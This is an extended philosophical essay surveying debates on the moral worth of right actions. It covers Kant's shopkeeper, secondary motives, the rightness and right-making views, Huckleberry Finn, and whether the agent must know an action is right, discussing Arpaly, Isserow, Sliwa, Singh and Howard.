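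The first test has another limit. Passing it shows that Ida's concern for fairness *would* have been enough to make her charge the fair price, but not that it motivated her. On a busy Saturday she may charge that price thinking only of her takings, even though her conscience would have kept her from overcharging if she had been tempted. Simmons has a similar case, in which a parent feeds her child out of love but would do it on principle if love failed to motivate her. He says the parent has moral worth but her action doesn't.

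### Duty as a secondary motive

Some Kantians have tried to explain how duty could matter to an action without prompting it. They distinguish a *primary* motive, which moves someone to act, from a *secondary* motive, which limits which other motives she will act on. In Isserow's example, Beth helps her friend John move house because he needs help and she promised. She isn't thinking about duty, but if a disaster nearby required her medical skills, she would go there instead out of duty.

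If duty can work in this way, Beth can act out of friendship and still, in a sense, act from duty. The idea is also meant to answer an objection from Bernard Williams. He imagined a man who can save either his drowning wife or a stranger, and thought the man would have "one thought too many" if he stopped to consider whether morality permits him to save his wife.

Baron, Herman and Stratton-Lake use secondary motives in different ways. Baron recommends putting our feelings "through a filter", but she is concerned more with how someone conducts her life as a whole than with single actions. Herman calls duty a "limiting condition" on other motives. She gives it this role when an action is merely permissible, such as Ida opening her shop on Sundays, but she thinks a required action has moral worth only if duty is the primary motive. Stratton-Lake makes the secondary motive part of the test for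 each action. As Isserow explains his view, the agent must act for the reasons that make the action right and be disposed to act on them only if she judges the action right.

Ida's Saturday sales fail Stratton-Lake's test because the hope of winning customers is not what makes her price right. This result is sensible, since otherwise a merchant could earn moral credit for every profitable sale just by having a conscience that would have objected to a dishonest one. Ida would pass if she charged the child fairly because the child didn't know the price, with duty only in the background.

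In *Duty and Moral Worth*, McCarty doubts that motives can be related in this way. He thinks a motive prompts us to act and competes with other motives, but can't inspect them. This may be mainly a dispute about the word "motive". A driver can hurry home to see her children and still watch her speed, whether or not we call her respect for the speed limit a second motive.

### Can a background motive earn credit?

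Isserow argues that secondary motives don't provide a plausible account of moral worth. In the first of two versions she considers, the *filter* version, the agent acts only if she judges that the action is permissible. Isserow objects that moral worth doesn't require this judgement. Devoted parents like those in her earlier example may never have asked whether their sacrifice was permissible, and small children can deserve praise before they fully grasp right and wrong. She doesn't share the view, suggested by Williams's objection, that such a judgement spoils an action, because our attachments can blind us to other people's claims.

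The *bodyguard* version, which Isserow attributes to Paul Benson, doesn't require the agent to make any judgement beforehand. Her conscience stays inactive until something suggests that she is about to do wrong, and then it stops her. This deals much better with Williams's husband, but Isserow thinks it makes duty irrelevant. She compares it to a group project in which Beth does all the work and her partner Don assures her that he would have intervened if she had fallen ill. Don deserves no credit for the project, however sincere he is. Isserow thinks duty likewise deserves no credit for an action if the agent's conscience was inactive throughout.

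She also finds Benson's version too demanding, since he requires a commitment to morality durable enough to withstand motives that might lead the agent astray. A woman who holds a stranger's baby while the stranger boards a train might have refused if she had been wearing a Gucci blouse. Her conscience is not very dependable, but she still seems to deserve credit for helping.

A defender could require only that the agent wouldn't have done *this* action if it had been wrong, whatever she is like in general. Isserow admits that this would largely answer the objection that the requirement is too demanding, though she thinks it still leaves too little room for quirks like the one about the blouse. Heitman (2025), in *Moral Worth and Motivational Demands*, likewise asks for an "appropriately deep" commitment to what matters, which need not be unshakeable. But weakening the requirement doesn't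 answer the objection that it is irrelevant, because a weaker commitment, like a strict one, can play no part in motivating the action.

Baron gives the best reply to that charge. She thinks that a commitment to duty not only sounds an alarm but also leads people to reflect on how they ought to live and to revise their plans, so it can help explain an action even when the agent isn't thinking about morality at the time. Suppose Ida decided years ago to charge everybody the same price because she thought it was unfair to charge children more. She now follows the policy out of habit and thinks mostly about her takings. Her sense of duty is less like Don than like a partner who planned the whole project, left Beth to write it up, and deserves a share of the credit.

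Isserow replies that Baron's view concerns a person's character, so it can't separate a flawed man's good deeds from his self-serving ones. Her example is a very selfish man who runs into a collapsing building to save a child out of compassion. He deserves credit for the rescue, but not for the right things he does to get ahead, and he has no general commitment to duty that could explain the difference.

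This is a good objection to making a background commitment *necessary* for moral worth, but it doesn't show that such a commitment can never earn credit. We can praise the selfish man for his compassion and also give Ida some credit for Saturday's prices, if her concern for fairness is part of why she charges them. If she had inherited the price list from her father and never had occasion to question it, her concern for fairness would have helped her customers no more than Don helped the project.

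## Must the agent care about rightness itself, or about what makes the action right?

Ida seems to deserve some credit for her concern for fairness, but that concern could take two forms. She might charge a child the fair price because she wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Or she might do it because the child doesn't know what coffee costs and she doesn't want to take advantage of him, without asking herself whether it is right. Many people have both motives, and philosophers disagree about which one earns the credit.

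On the *rightness view*, an action has moral worth only if the agent is moved by the fact that it is right. On the *right-making view*, she must instead be moved by the features that make it right. Arpaly defends the right-making view, arguing that people deserve praise for doing the right thing when they do it for "the reasons making it right". Markovits's similar definition, quoted in *From duty for the right reasons* (Toppinen 2018), requires the agent's reasons for acting to coincide with the reasons that morally justify the action. Markovits adds that such an agent is moved by the facts that explain why morality demands the action, not by the thought that morality demands it.

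On both views, Kant's shopkeeper deserves no credit. He charges the fair price because it is profitable, not because it is right or because of anything that makes it right. His fair dealing is an accident on either view, because he is motivated by the wrong thing.

Since most decent people care about both things, it is hard to find a case that separates them. Arpaly suggests a test. Diana cares only about doing what is right, and Deirdre cares only about the things that in fact make actions right, such as other people's welfare. Both behave well until a very clever teacher convinces them that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Suppose the teacher's doctrine is that merchants ought to charge ignorant customers more. Diana raises her prices at once. Deirdre believes the teacher too, but she goes on charging children the fair price, and if anyone asks, she might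 say "screw morality". (Philosophers often call Diana's motive a concern for morality *de dicto* and Deirdre's a concern for morality *de re*.)

### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known character who acts like Deirdre is the hero of Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Everyone Huck knows thinks that helping a slave escape is stealing, and it never occurs to him to doubt it. His conscience troubles him. He thinks people should be loyal to their friends, but that property matters more, and Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never harmed him. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't find one, and resolves to do it. When he gets the perfect opportunity, he finds that he can't. He lies to protect Jim, scolds himself for not having "the spunk of a rabbit", and decides that since being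 good is so hard, he may as well stay bad.

Later in the novel, Huck faces the choice again. As OUPblog retells it, he keeps remembering Jim's kindness to him, and with trembling hands he declares, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell".

Whether Huck deserves credit depends on why he couldn't betray Jim. Jonathan Bennett, who introduced the case into this debate in 1974, thought Huck was simply soft-hearted. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no credit if he had been moved by something like our fondness for animals with big eyes. But on her reading, as Huck talks to Jim, he keeps noticing, without ever reflecting on it, that Jim is a person much like himself, with the same language and the same superstitions. At one point he is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim, which would be unthinkable if he really saw Jim as property. Arpaly thinks this awareness of Jim as a person is largely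 what stops Huck from giving him up.

On this reading Huck does not believe "anywhere in his head" that he is doing right. Yet he helps Jim because Jim is a person, and that is a large part of what makes helping him right. Arpaly calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". If she is right that he deserves credit, a concern for duty can't be the reason. That concern can't have been operating in the background either, as it might be for Ida, because Huck knew he was acting against his conscience.

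Arpaly thinks that people also do the right thing against their own moral beliefs in ordinary life, though few have to defy their whole society to help a friend. Some students preach selfishness from Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, then lose sleep helping their classmates. In her newer paper, Arpaly describes Ted, who thinks that drinking and gambling are immoral and concludes that he isn't a very moral person. But he wants his friends to be happy, and when Clarissa is having a crisis, he buys her a drink because he correctly thinks it will help her relax and talk. Although he thinks that offering people alcohol is wrong, he does the right thing for the reason that makes it right.

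Arpaly also describes someone who wants to do right and still deserves no credit. Ron is an extremist who believes that killing people is generally permissible but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He very much wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, and holds back only because he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing, but he thinks it right only because Tamara is Jewish, which has no moral importance. Together, Huck and Ron are meant to show that a concern for rightness is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral worth.

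### Did Huck do the right thing by accident?

In *Trying to Act Rightly*, Johnson King (2018) compares Huck Finn with Finn, the stormtrooper in *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*. After seeing his comrades slaughter people, Finn frees a captured pilot. When the pilot asks why he is helping, Finn answers, "Because it's the right thing to do." Johnson King thinks Finn deserves credit for doing the right thing and Huck, as Arpaly describes him, does not. On her account, an action has moral worth if and only if the agent *deliberately* does the right thing, which means trying to act rightly and succeeding.

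Her argument against Huck starts from the non-accidentality condition, which both sides accept. She claims that we do something by accident whenever we have no idea that we are doing it. Arpaly insists that Huck has no idea he is doing right. It follows that he does right by accident, so his action lacks moral worth.

The argument depends on the claim about accidents, which Johnson King supports with examples. In one, a dancer improvises a piece, and her movements happen to spell out Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore. She doesn't know semaphore and has never read the poem. She chose the movements that make her dance a rendition of the *Elegy*, but she performed the *Elegy* by accident. Johnson King thinks Huck is in the same position. He chose to protect a person, and protecting this person is what makes his action right, but he didn't know that it made his action right.

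The movements spell a poem only because of the conventions of semaphore, and Johnson King argues that Huck's reason for helping Jim depends on circumstances too. If Jim were a serial killer on the run, his being a person would not make it right to help him get away. Johnson King is replying to the possible objection that the two cases differ because protecting a person is right in itself.

She thinks Huck deserves some praise because he cares about Jim, which is a good trait. But in her view, this makes him praiseworthy *while* he does the right thing, not *for* doing it.

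The claim about accidents seems too strong. A five-year-old who says "went" rather than "goed" doesn't know that she is using an irregular past tense, and she might not understand if we told her. But she doesn't use it by accident, because she has learned how people talk about the past. The dancer has learned nothing about semaphore, so if the code had been different, she would have made the same movements and spelled nonsense. Huck, on Arpaly's reading, looks more like the child, because he has learned to respond to Jim as a person, though nobody has taught him that morality requires this.

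Johnson King could answer that the child must have some inkling of grammar, even if she can't put it into words. But then Huck may have an inkling that helping Jim is right. Johnson King says that this is a natural way to read Twain, and that if Huck grasps the rightness of his action "at some level", he can deserve credit on her kind of view. She objects to giving him credit if he has no such inkling.

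### Is it a fetish to care about rightness?

Defenders of the right-making view have their own complaint about the stormtrooper. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), in a passage that Tal and Tierney quote, Michael Smith writes that good people care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their children and friends. Caring only about doing what one believes to be right, he says, is "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue". A shopkeeper who is indifferent to the children she serves, and keeps her prices fair only so that she will have done right, seems to have missed the point of fair prices.

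Smith's complaint is about people who care only about rightness. Singh therefore thinks philosophers exaggerate the complaint's importance, and he cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's remark that caring about being moral is not the same as being obsessed with it. The shopkeeper could care about the children and also want to do right by them.

Johnson King argues that the complaint, if sound, would also apply to motives that Smith admires, such as wanting to be fair. A price is fair because of further facts about it, for example that everyone else pays the same. So a person can want to be fair, whatever fairness turns out to involve, and be mistaken about what that is, just as she can with rightness. If wanting to be fair isn't fetishistic, it is hard to see why wanting to do right should be. This is a good reply to the objection that a concern for rightness can lead people with false beliefs to act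 wrongly. It is less effective against Smith's feeling that the shopkeeper is too detached from her customers, since wanting to be fair to a child at least involves thinking about how one treats the child.

Isserow defends the motive of duty even when it is an agent's only motive. *Moral Worth: Having it Both Ways* (2020) describes "Schmuck Finn", who had Huck's upbringing but has also read some moral philosophy, which convinced him that slavery is wrong. He still feels contempt for people of other races and can't shake the impression that he is better than them. When he has to decide whether to let Jim go, he struggles with these feelings, and he helps only because he wants to do what is right. Isserow admits that Schmuck Finn may well be a schmuck, but thinks he deserves praise for helping, because he questions his own feelings and refuses to act on them.

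Isserow suspects that the charge of fetishism relies on a childish picture in which conscience is like Jiminy Cricket in *Pinocchio*, who has a set of rules and speaks up when we are tempted. Anyone who merely obeyed such a voice would be following rules for their own sake. A mature conscience also involves asking whether the rules are the right ones and recognising that other people have claims on us.

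Schmuck seems to deserve credit, and it would be perverse to think less of his action because he had to overcome his contempt to do it. But it matters that he followed the book's arguments. If he had understood only its last line, "So it is right to help people escape from slavery", and simply obeyed it, we would be much less inclined to praise him. The example is most convincing if his desire to do right includes some grasp of why Jim has a claim to be free, but then it is less clear that rightness *alone* moves him. Isserow reports that Arpaly similarly suspects that when we praise someone for being honest because it is right, we may be assuming that she also cares about the truth.

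### The surgeon, the hard truth and the house move

Singh argues that each view gives credit to some people who do the right thing by accident. He first criticizes the right-making view. Jack, a surgeon, is out hiking when a venomous snake bites a stranger, who faints. Jack makes a cut near the bite to drain the venom. In the story this is the right thing to do, partly because it drains the venom. But Jack has no particular concern for doing right. He makes the cut because draining venom from wounds fascinates him. He obviously deserves no moral credit, even though his reason for making the cut is part of what makes it right.

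Singh grants that defenders of the right-making view can exclude this case by counting only features that matter morally in themselves. So he changes the story to make Jack interested in saving lives, just as he was interested in draining venom, while still seeing nothing morally significant about it. Singh thinks Jack deserves no more credit than before, because the two cases are morally the same from Jack's point of view. He admits that we react to them slightly differently, but suggests that this is only because an interest in venom is creepy.

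Singh's verdict is convincing only if we picture Jack's interest in saving lives as a hobby. A hobbyist may be pleased that the snake bit someone and disappointed if the stranger recovers without him, because he cares about performing rescues, not about the stranger. But if Jack would have been happier had the snake missed, then he cares whether the stranger lives. A defender of the right-making view can reasonably give him credit for that, even if he never thinks about morality.

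His next case is harder to answer. Anna can either tell a friend a painful truth or lie to spare her feelings. She cares deeply about telling the truth and not at all about her friend's feelings, so she tells the truth without a second thought. Telling her friend is right on balance, and it is right because it is the truth. Singh thinks Anna deserves no credit for doing the right thing. Whether she ought to tell her friend depended on how the truth weighed against the pain it would cause, and she never weighed them.

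Arpaly has since reached a milder verdict on a similar case. She imagines cheering up a sad student by telling him that somebody liked his work. This is true, and telling him is right, but she would have said it even if it had been false, which would have been wrong. She suggests that if morality is partly about benevolence and partly about respecting people's autonomy, her benevolence earns her partial credit. Giving her none would put her in the same class as Kant's shopkeeper, which seems harsh. We could say the same of Anna, whose honesty responds to one thing that matters even though she is blind to another.

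Singh argues against the rightness view using the example of Simon, whose friend needs last-minute help moving house. Simon helps because it is right, but he thinks the right thing to do is whatever benefits one's friends and harms one's enemies. Singh argues that, given this theory, Simon's desire to do right leads him to do it only by accident. Simon is a less extreme version of Ron because helping friends often is right, so we may feel less sure about him.

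Singh acknowledges that none of the philosophers he criticises holds the rightness view in so simple a form. Paulina Sliwa also requires the agent to know that the action is right, and Johnson King requires her to do right deliberately. Singh replies that a defender of the right-making view could add a knowledge requirement too, so we can't use such additions to decide which motive earns the credit.

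### Acting on moral reasons as such

Singh concludes that the agent must care about both, and that the two concerns must be connected. On his account, a right action has moral worth if and only if the agent does it on the basis of *sufficient moral reasons as such*. Moral reasons are sufficient when they favour an action strongly enough to make it right. The agent acts on them *as such* when they move her because she takes them to count morally, and to count for enough.

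Lena could meet this standard when she charges a child the fair price. The child's ignorance of the going rate moves her because she sees it as a moral reason that outweighs her wish for a few more coins. Her concern for doing right determines which facts she treats as reasons and how much weight she gives them, but she doesn't count the rightness of charging the fair price as an additional reason.

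Jack fails the test because he doesn't regard anything as a moral reason. Anna fails because she doesn't care what the balance of reasons is. Simon wants to do right, but he isn't moved by the considerations that make it right to help his friend.

Singh also hopes that giving the concern for rightness this guiding role will avoid a difficulty that Toppinen raises for combining the two views. Suppose Michonne lures a horde of zombies away from a village because she believes it is right. If moral beliefs represent the world as being a certain way, as other beliefs do, then her reason for acting is that it is right, just as someone who takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining acts for the reason that it is raining. But the rightness of an action is not one of the features that *make* it right, so the more Michonne acts from duty, the less she acts for right-making reasons. Toppinen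 would avoid this result by denying that moral beliefs represent the world in this way. Singh concedes much less, denying only that the concern for rightness has to supply one of the agent's reasons.

Huck is the obvious test for Singh's account. Singh accepts that Huck deserves no credit if he really sees nothing morally significant in Jim's being a person. But he thinks this description fails to explain why Jim's personhood moves Huck so strongly, and would turn Huck into "a kind of personhood fetishist". He finds it more plausible that Huck tacitly judges that he ought to help Jim, although Huck would never put it that way. On this reading, Singh's account gives Huck credit.

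This may well be the better account of the boy in the novel. People often hold a view they would deny holding, and Huck's official morality came from other people. But it saves Singh's theory by changing the example, and not every example is so easy to change. Ted buys Clarissa a drink because he wants her to feel better. That wish explains what he does without our supposing that he also tacitly judges it to be right, and he can have the wish without first thinking of her happiness as a moral reason. Singh's requirement is much more persuasive when reasons conflict, as they do for Anna, because it is hard to see how someone could settle such a conflict well without caring what the right answer was.

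### Arpaly's argument against having it both ways

A simpler view, which Isserow calls *pluralism*, is that an action has moral worth if the agent is moved either by its being right or by what makes it right. Huck and Schmuck then both deserve credit. On Isserow's version, neither motive is in general better than the other. Hurka has also defended the view that either motive is enough.

In *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, a paper for volume 20 of *Oxford Studies in Metaethics*, Arpaly argues that pluralism is inconsistent and that the two motives can't both confer moral worth. She doesn't try to show which one does.

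1. A motive that confers moral worth on right actions is never the motive of a blameworthy action, leaving aside self-deception, mixed motives and the like.
2. A concern for rightness sometimes leads people to do wrong because they honestly believe it is right.
3. So if a concern for rightness confers moral worth, an honest belief that one is acting rightly excuses one from blame.
4. If believing that an action is right excuses people from blame for it, then believing that an action is wrong deprives them of credit for it.
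5. If believing that an action is wrong deprives people of credit, then people like Huck deserve none.
6. So if a concern for rightness confers moral worth, people like Huck deserve no credit.
7. If a concern for right-making features confers moral worth, people like Huck do deserve credit.
8. So the two concerns can't both confer moral worth.

Arpaly's reason for the first step is the thought that "at least you tried". Kant says that a good will shines like a jewel even when it achieves nothing. Arpaly thinks we can hardly blame someone who acts from a good will and does wrong only because she isn't very clever.

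The fourth step relies on a comparison with ignorance of ordinary facts. If Eve gives Sasha poison, believing that it is vitamins, she isn't to blame for poisoning him. If she gives him vitamins, believing that they are poison, she deserves no credit for improving his health, even if she wasn't trying to kill him and just enjoys watching him swallow purple pills. Such factual mistakes can therefore remove credit as well as blame. Arpaly argues that if false *moral* beliefs excuse people at all, they should work in the same way. Huck believes that he is doing wrong, so he would then lose his credit just as Eve does.

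The disagreement is clearest with people who follow terrible moral beliefs, such as a Nazi who kills because he sincerely thinks it is his duty. If a concern for rightness confers moral worth, Arpaly's argument implies that he is excused, whereas if a concern for right-making features does, he is not. A pluralist, who thinks both concerns confer moral worth, seems to have to say that he is both excused and not excused.

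One might answer that a concern for rightness confers only *some* moral worth. Arpaly replies with an imagined woman whose motives are 40 per cent benevolence, 20 per cent respect for autonomy, 20 per cent fairness and 20 per cent concern for whatever she takes to be moral. If she has racist moral views, her concern for morality can be enough to make her act wrongly. Either we blame her, in which case her mixture of motives can't confer full moral worth, or we excuse her because of her false beliefs, in which case Huck's false beliefs deprive him of credit.

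For Arpaly, moral worth depends on a tight connection between the content of the motive and morality. She says explicitly that it doesn't come from "statistical reliability or modal robustness", so how often a motive leads to wrong action doesn't matter. A motive could pass her first step while producing nothing but disasters, as long as nobody was to blame for them. A desire for a tax deduction lacks the connection to morality, however regularly it leads people to give to charity.

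### A pluralist answer

The fourth step is the weakest. When Eve gives Sasha vitamins that she believes to be poison, her mistake rules out both of the motives that a pluralist admires. She can't be doing it because it is right or for the sake of his health, since she thinks it will kill him. Huck's mistake rules out only the first motive, because he still knows that Jim is a person who wants to be free and can help him for that reason. A pluralist can therefore say that a false belief removes credit only when it leaves the agent with no good motive to act on. That rule treats moral and factual mistakes alike, and it lets Huck keep his credit even if an honest belief that one is acting rightly does excuse wrongdoing. It also answers the argument about partial credit, which relies on the fourth step too.

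The pluralist still has to answer the case of the Nazi. If wanting to do right is a good enough motive to earn credit, and the first step is true, then a perfectly honest Nazi is not to blame. Isserow's paper, which appeared before Arpaly's, contains a partial answer. Isserow assumes that people who act from duty deserve credit only if they are *justified* in believing that they are acting rightly, and suggests that we underestimate how hard it is to imagine a slaveholder who was justified in thinking slavery permissible. On some accounts of evidence, actual slaveholders had excellent evidence that it was wrong. The same is presumably true of the Nazi, since his victims were in front of him.

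Arpaly still thinks honest moral error is common. Kant believed that masturbation was a grave wrong, most likely because his parents, his teachers and everyone else in Europe believed it too. People often make honest mistakes in logic and mathematics, so presumably they can make them in ethics as well. But a pluralist can accept this. It doesn't seem outrageous to excuse someone who acts wrongly on a belief that nobody around him has ever questioned, particularly if the wrong is small. Excusing him is hard to accept only for atrocities, where an honest and blameless belief is also hardest to imagine.

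A pluralist who finds even this too generous could reject the first step instead. Tal and Tierney argue that both kinds of motive affect how much blame people deserve. In their example, Cecile, Sebastian and Isabelle each reveal a friend's embarrassing secret, knowing that it is wrong. Cecile wants to be popular and is sorry to be doing wrong. Sebastian wants to humiliate his friend. Isabelle wants to be popular, like Cecile, but she also wants to do wrong. Sebastian and Isabelle both seem more blameworthy than Cecile, Sebastian because of how he regards his friend and Isabelle because of how she regards morality. If blame depends on both, then a man who kills from a sense of duty could be less blameworthy than a sadist and still be very blameworthy, because he gave no weight to his victims' lives. A motive could then earn someone credit for a right action without clearing him of blame for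 a wrong one. But the pluralist would have to give up the idea, which Arpaly took from Kant's jewel, that trying one's best to do right is always an excuse.

Arpaly also challenges the pluralist to say whether a good person would react to the clever teacher like Diana or like Deirdre. Deirdre is right about what to charge, and Diana is wrong. But the teacher tricked Diana, and we can't tell from her new prices why she charged fair ones the day before. Arpaly agrees that moral worth doesn't depend on what a motive would lead someone to do in other circumstances. So we can think Deirdre's motive is safer around clever teachers and still give both women credit for the fair prices they charged before the teacher came.

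## Must the agent know that the action is right?

Diana gave up a true moral belief as soon as a clever teacher argued against it. In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares knowledge with true beliefs like hers. He imagines two guides to the town of Larissa, one who knows the road and another who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road it is. As long as the second guide keeps that opinion, Socrates says, he is "just as good a guide" as the first. Meno wonders why anyone should then prize knowledge more highly.

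Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works were said to be able to move. The statues are valuable if you tie them up, but otherwise they run away. True opinions also do nothing but good while they stay, but they run away unless someone fastens them with "causal reasoning", or "an account of the reason why" in the translation that Sally Haslanger gives her students in *Text Analysis Presentation*. They then become knowledge.

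Plato worries that we may later lose a true opinion, but an opinion can also be true only by luck from the start. Suppose the second guide picked the left fork because it looked prettier. If he is stubborn, he may believe for the rest of his life that it leads to Larissa, and he will still get there only by luck. Like the shopkeeper who copies his father's fair prices, he is right but seems to lack knowledge.

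### Jean's lift

Paulina Sliwa makes knowledge a condition of moral worth in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016). On her view, as Tal and Tierney quote it, a right action has moral worth if and only if "concern for doing what's right" motivates it, along with "knowledge that it is the right thing to do". Otto may know that the fair price is right, but he lacks the concern. (Johnson King asks only for a belief that the action is right, so on her account the man who copies his father would seem to deserve credit.)

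Sliwa's main example is Jean, whose friend has missed her bus and is about to be late for an important meeting. Jean gives her friend a lift because she wants to spare her great embarrassment. We are to assume that the lift is right because it spares the friend embarrassment, so Jean is moved by exactly what makes her action right. Sliwa nevertheless thinks that the lift has no moral worth, because it is a fluke that Jean did the right thing, even though it is no fluke that she spared her friend embarrassment. Sliwa asks what Jean would have done if the only way to spare her friend had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend.

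The question is unfair to Jean if it suggests that she would have considered murder. Sliwa's underlying point is that a reason for an action is not always a good enough reason to do it. Sparing a friend embarrassment is a reason to act, but other considerations can outweigh it, and nothing in Jean's motive reflects them. If an action is right, by contrast, the reasons for it are strong enough.

Knowledge is supposed to give Jean a "counterfactually stable link" between her motive and right action, a phrase Isserow quotes from Sliwa. A belief that amounts to knowledge is *safe*, meaning the person could not easily have been mistaken. Suppose a neighbour had needed Jean to drive him to hospital that morning, which would have made it wrong to drive her friend to work. If Jean's judgement is good enough for knowledge, she would have stopped thinking that giving her friend a lift was right. Since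 she wants to do what is right, she would then have lost her motive for doing it.

This makes Jean's judgement stable, but it doesn't make her willpower stable. Lena may always know that the fair price is right and still sometimes give in to temptation. On Sliwa's view, the fair prices Lena does charge can have moral worth. The dog-lover can also deserve credit for rescuing the strangers, as long as he wants to do right and knows that the rescue is right, whatever he would have done if his dog had been in danger. So Sliwa can say that she looks only at the motives that actually produced an action, as the pertinence constraint requires.

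### John and the drowning child

Isserow thinks that Sliwa's view technically meets the constraint but defeats part of its purpose. Knowledge has to be safe, so Sliwa's requirement still demands something of the agent in other circumstances. For Isserow, the constraint was partly meant to avoid such demands, because they deny moral worth to people who plainly deserve some.

Requiring knowledge could have odd results in Diana's case. Suppose the clever teacher rents the room above her shop on Monday but doesn't speak to her until Tuesday. On Monday she could easily have met him on the stairs and come to a mistaken view about what to charge. If this means that she no longer knows what is right, her prices on Monday lose their moral worth because he is upstairs. Sliwa could answer that we should count only the mistakes Diana might have made by judging in the way she actually did, without the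 teacher's influence. Many philosophers restrict safety in this way, and the restriction handles Diana's case but doesn't help with people who are unsure when they act.

Isserow's example is John, who sees a child drowning in the ocean. He is morally required to save her but doesn't know it, because he isn't sure whether doing so would violate his duties to himself. He is justifiably a little more confident that he must save her than that he need not, so he jumps in and brings her back. Sliwa has to deny that the rescue has moral worth. That seems harsh, since John cared enough about doing right to take a serious risk when he was only slightly more confident than not that he had to.

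Isserow says that her objection doesn't depend on the case of the drowning child, where it is hard to imagine a decent man having such doubts. People often have to act before they have settled a moral question. A nurse may be only fairly sure that she ought to tell a patient the truth, and have no time to study the ethics of deception. If she tells him because it seems right on balance, her doubts are a poor reason to deny her credit.

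Sliwa anticipates the complaint that she is ungenerous, and replies with the example of Peter, who despite his best efforts gives money to a charity that makes a famine worse. She thinks that he deserves no credit for that donation, but that he can deserve credit for giving away part of his income and for following expert advice, if he knew that those things were right. She observes that "most actions are complex", so someone who does wrong may also be doing something right.

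Isserow replies that John's case has no such complexity. John sees a child drowning and saves her. The rescue is what we most want to praise him for, even though we could divide it into scanning the water, swimming towards the child and pulling her out, and praise him only for the first two. Peter's donation was also wrong, which is a good reason not to praise him for it, whereas John's rescue was right.

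A further objection concerns people's general beliefs about morality. Sliwa allows that someone with a false moral theory can still have moral knowledge, just as a physicist who accepted Newton's theory could know a lot about motion. Lorentzon's master's thesis, *Moral Worth, Moral Awareness, and Virtuous Motives* (2021), offers a more difficult case. Al is an *error theorist*, who thinks that no action is really right or wrong. He gives to the Red Cross because he wants to relieve children's suffering. If he is consistent, he doesn't believe that his donation is right, so he can't know that it is. It would be strange if he lost all credit for the donation because he accepted this theory. One could reply that Al tacitly knows that donating is right, and Lorentzon himself thinks that moral worth requires at least an implicit moral belief. But if Al can meet the requirement while sincerely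 denying that he does, it is much weaker than Sliwa's seems to be.

### Cara's coin

Isserow doesn't conclude that beliefs are irrelevant. She describes Cara, who has no idea whether she has a duty to give to famine relief, but very much wants to do her duty if she has one. Cara tosses a coin, with tails meaning yes. It lands tails, so she gives the money. We can suppose this was the right thing to do. Cara cares about doing right and has done it, but only by accident.

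Isserow is a pluralist about motives, but she also requires the agent to bring about the right action *competently*. She takes this idea from Gwen Bradford's work on achievement and, like Bradford, explains competence in terms of justified beliefs. John is justified in believing that he ought to save the child, and how well he swims doesn't matter here. Cara isn't justified in believing that she ought to give, so her donation isn't a moral achievement.

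A more reliable coin wouldn't help Cara. Suppose that, unknown to her, a neighbour has fixed the coin so that it always gives the right answer. She would then do her duty whenever she tossed it, but she would still be guessing. Isserow accepts this consequence and would not praise someone whose moral beliefs were reliably true but whose success seemed, from that person's own point of view, a complete accident.

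The difference between John and Cara is smaller than Isserow's theory implies. Suppose John is 52 per cent confident that he must save the child, and Cara is 50 per cent confident that she must give. Being 52 per cent confident that it will rain hardly justifies believing that it will rain. If the same is true of moral beliefs, John has no justified belief either, and Isserow would have to deny him credit along with Cara. She could avoid this by requiring only that the agent's evidence favour the action on balance. That seems a sensible change, but two percentage points can't be the whole difference between them, because John acts on his own view of what he owes to the child and to himself, while Cara lets a coin decide.

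Isserow also requires people who are moved by right-making features to be justified in thinking that they ought to act. She allows that compassion can provide this justification without reflection. But Huck Finn doesn't think that he ought to help Jim, so he can deserve credit on her theory only if it is enough to have good grounds for that belief without holding it. What he has learned about Jim on the raft could give him those grounds.

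Jean presumably has a justified belief too. Isserow says only that we can't deny Jean's lift moral worth on the ground that Jean did right by accident, not that the lift has moral worth.

### Could Jean easily have done wrong?

Howard (2021) also defends Jean, but accepts more of what Sliwa says about luck. In *One Desire Too Many*, he agrees that nobody deserves credit for an accidentally right action. He also agrees that Jean's reason for giving the lift was good enough today but could easily have been insufficient. He calls this *sufficiency luck* and argues that it is compatible with moral worth.

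Suppose Jean's car had broken down and she could have got her friend to the meeting only by stealing another. Sparing her friend embarrassment would not have been a good enough reason to do that. But it doesn't follow that Jean could easily have done wrong, since she might have refused to steal a car. Howard thinks Sliwa moves too quickly from a claim about Jean's reason to a claim about what Jean would do. We can't assume that Jean would still act for the same reason if her circumstances changed, because good people respond to such changes.

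He compares her to a footballer who scores from a difficult position. If the ball had landed a centimetre to the left, the same kick would have missed. That doesn't make the goal a fluke, because the footballer would have kicked differently.

Howard also uses football to argue that the agent needn't even believe that she is acting rightly. His imaginary star, Renaldo, is so humble and has such high standards that he doesn't think any of his plays are great. He is just trying to score or to help his team-mates. Yet he plays brilliantly because of his talent, training and know-how, not by accident. Sliwa grants that Huck is a good boy but denies that his helping Jim has moral worth, because he doesn't know that it is right. Howard replies that Huck's good character led him to help Jim, so, as with Renaldo, it was not just luck that he did the right thing.

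Renaldo's case casts doubt on Sliwa's argument because it shows that someone can succeed by more than luck without thinking of what he does as a success. But it doesn't show which motives earn moral credit. Renaldo would be just as great a footballer if he cared only about his salary, whereas a merchant who cares only about money gets no moral credit, however skilfully he works out the fair price.

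Howard's reply about the broken car creates a problem. He says that if Jean *would* have stolen a car, this does seem to undermine the moral worth of the lift she actually gave. Her credit then depends on what she would have done in worse circumstances. The dog-lover could also lose credit if Howard counts the possibility of his dog falling in, and Howard admits that he hasn't worked out which possibilities matter. Isserow's defence of Jean avoids this problem because she never asks what Jean would have done about the car.

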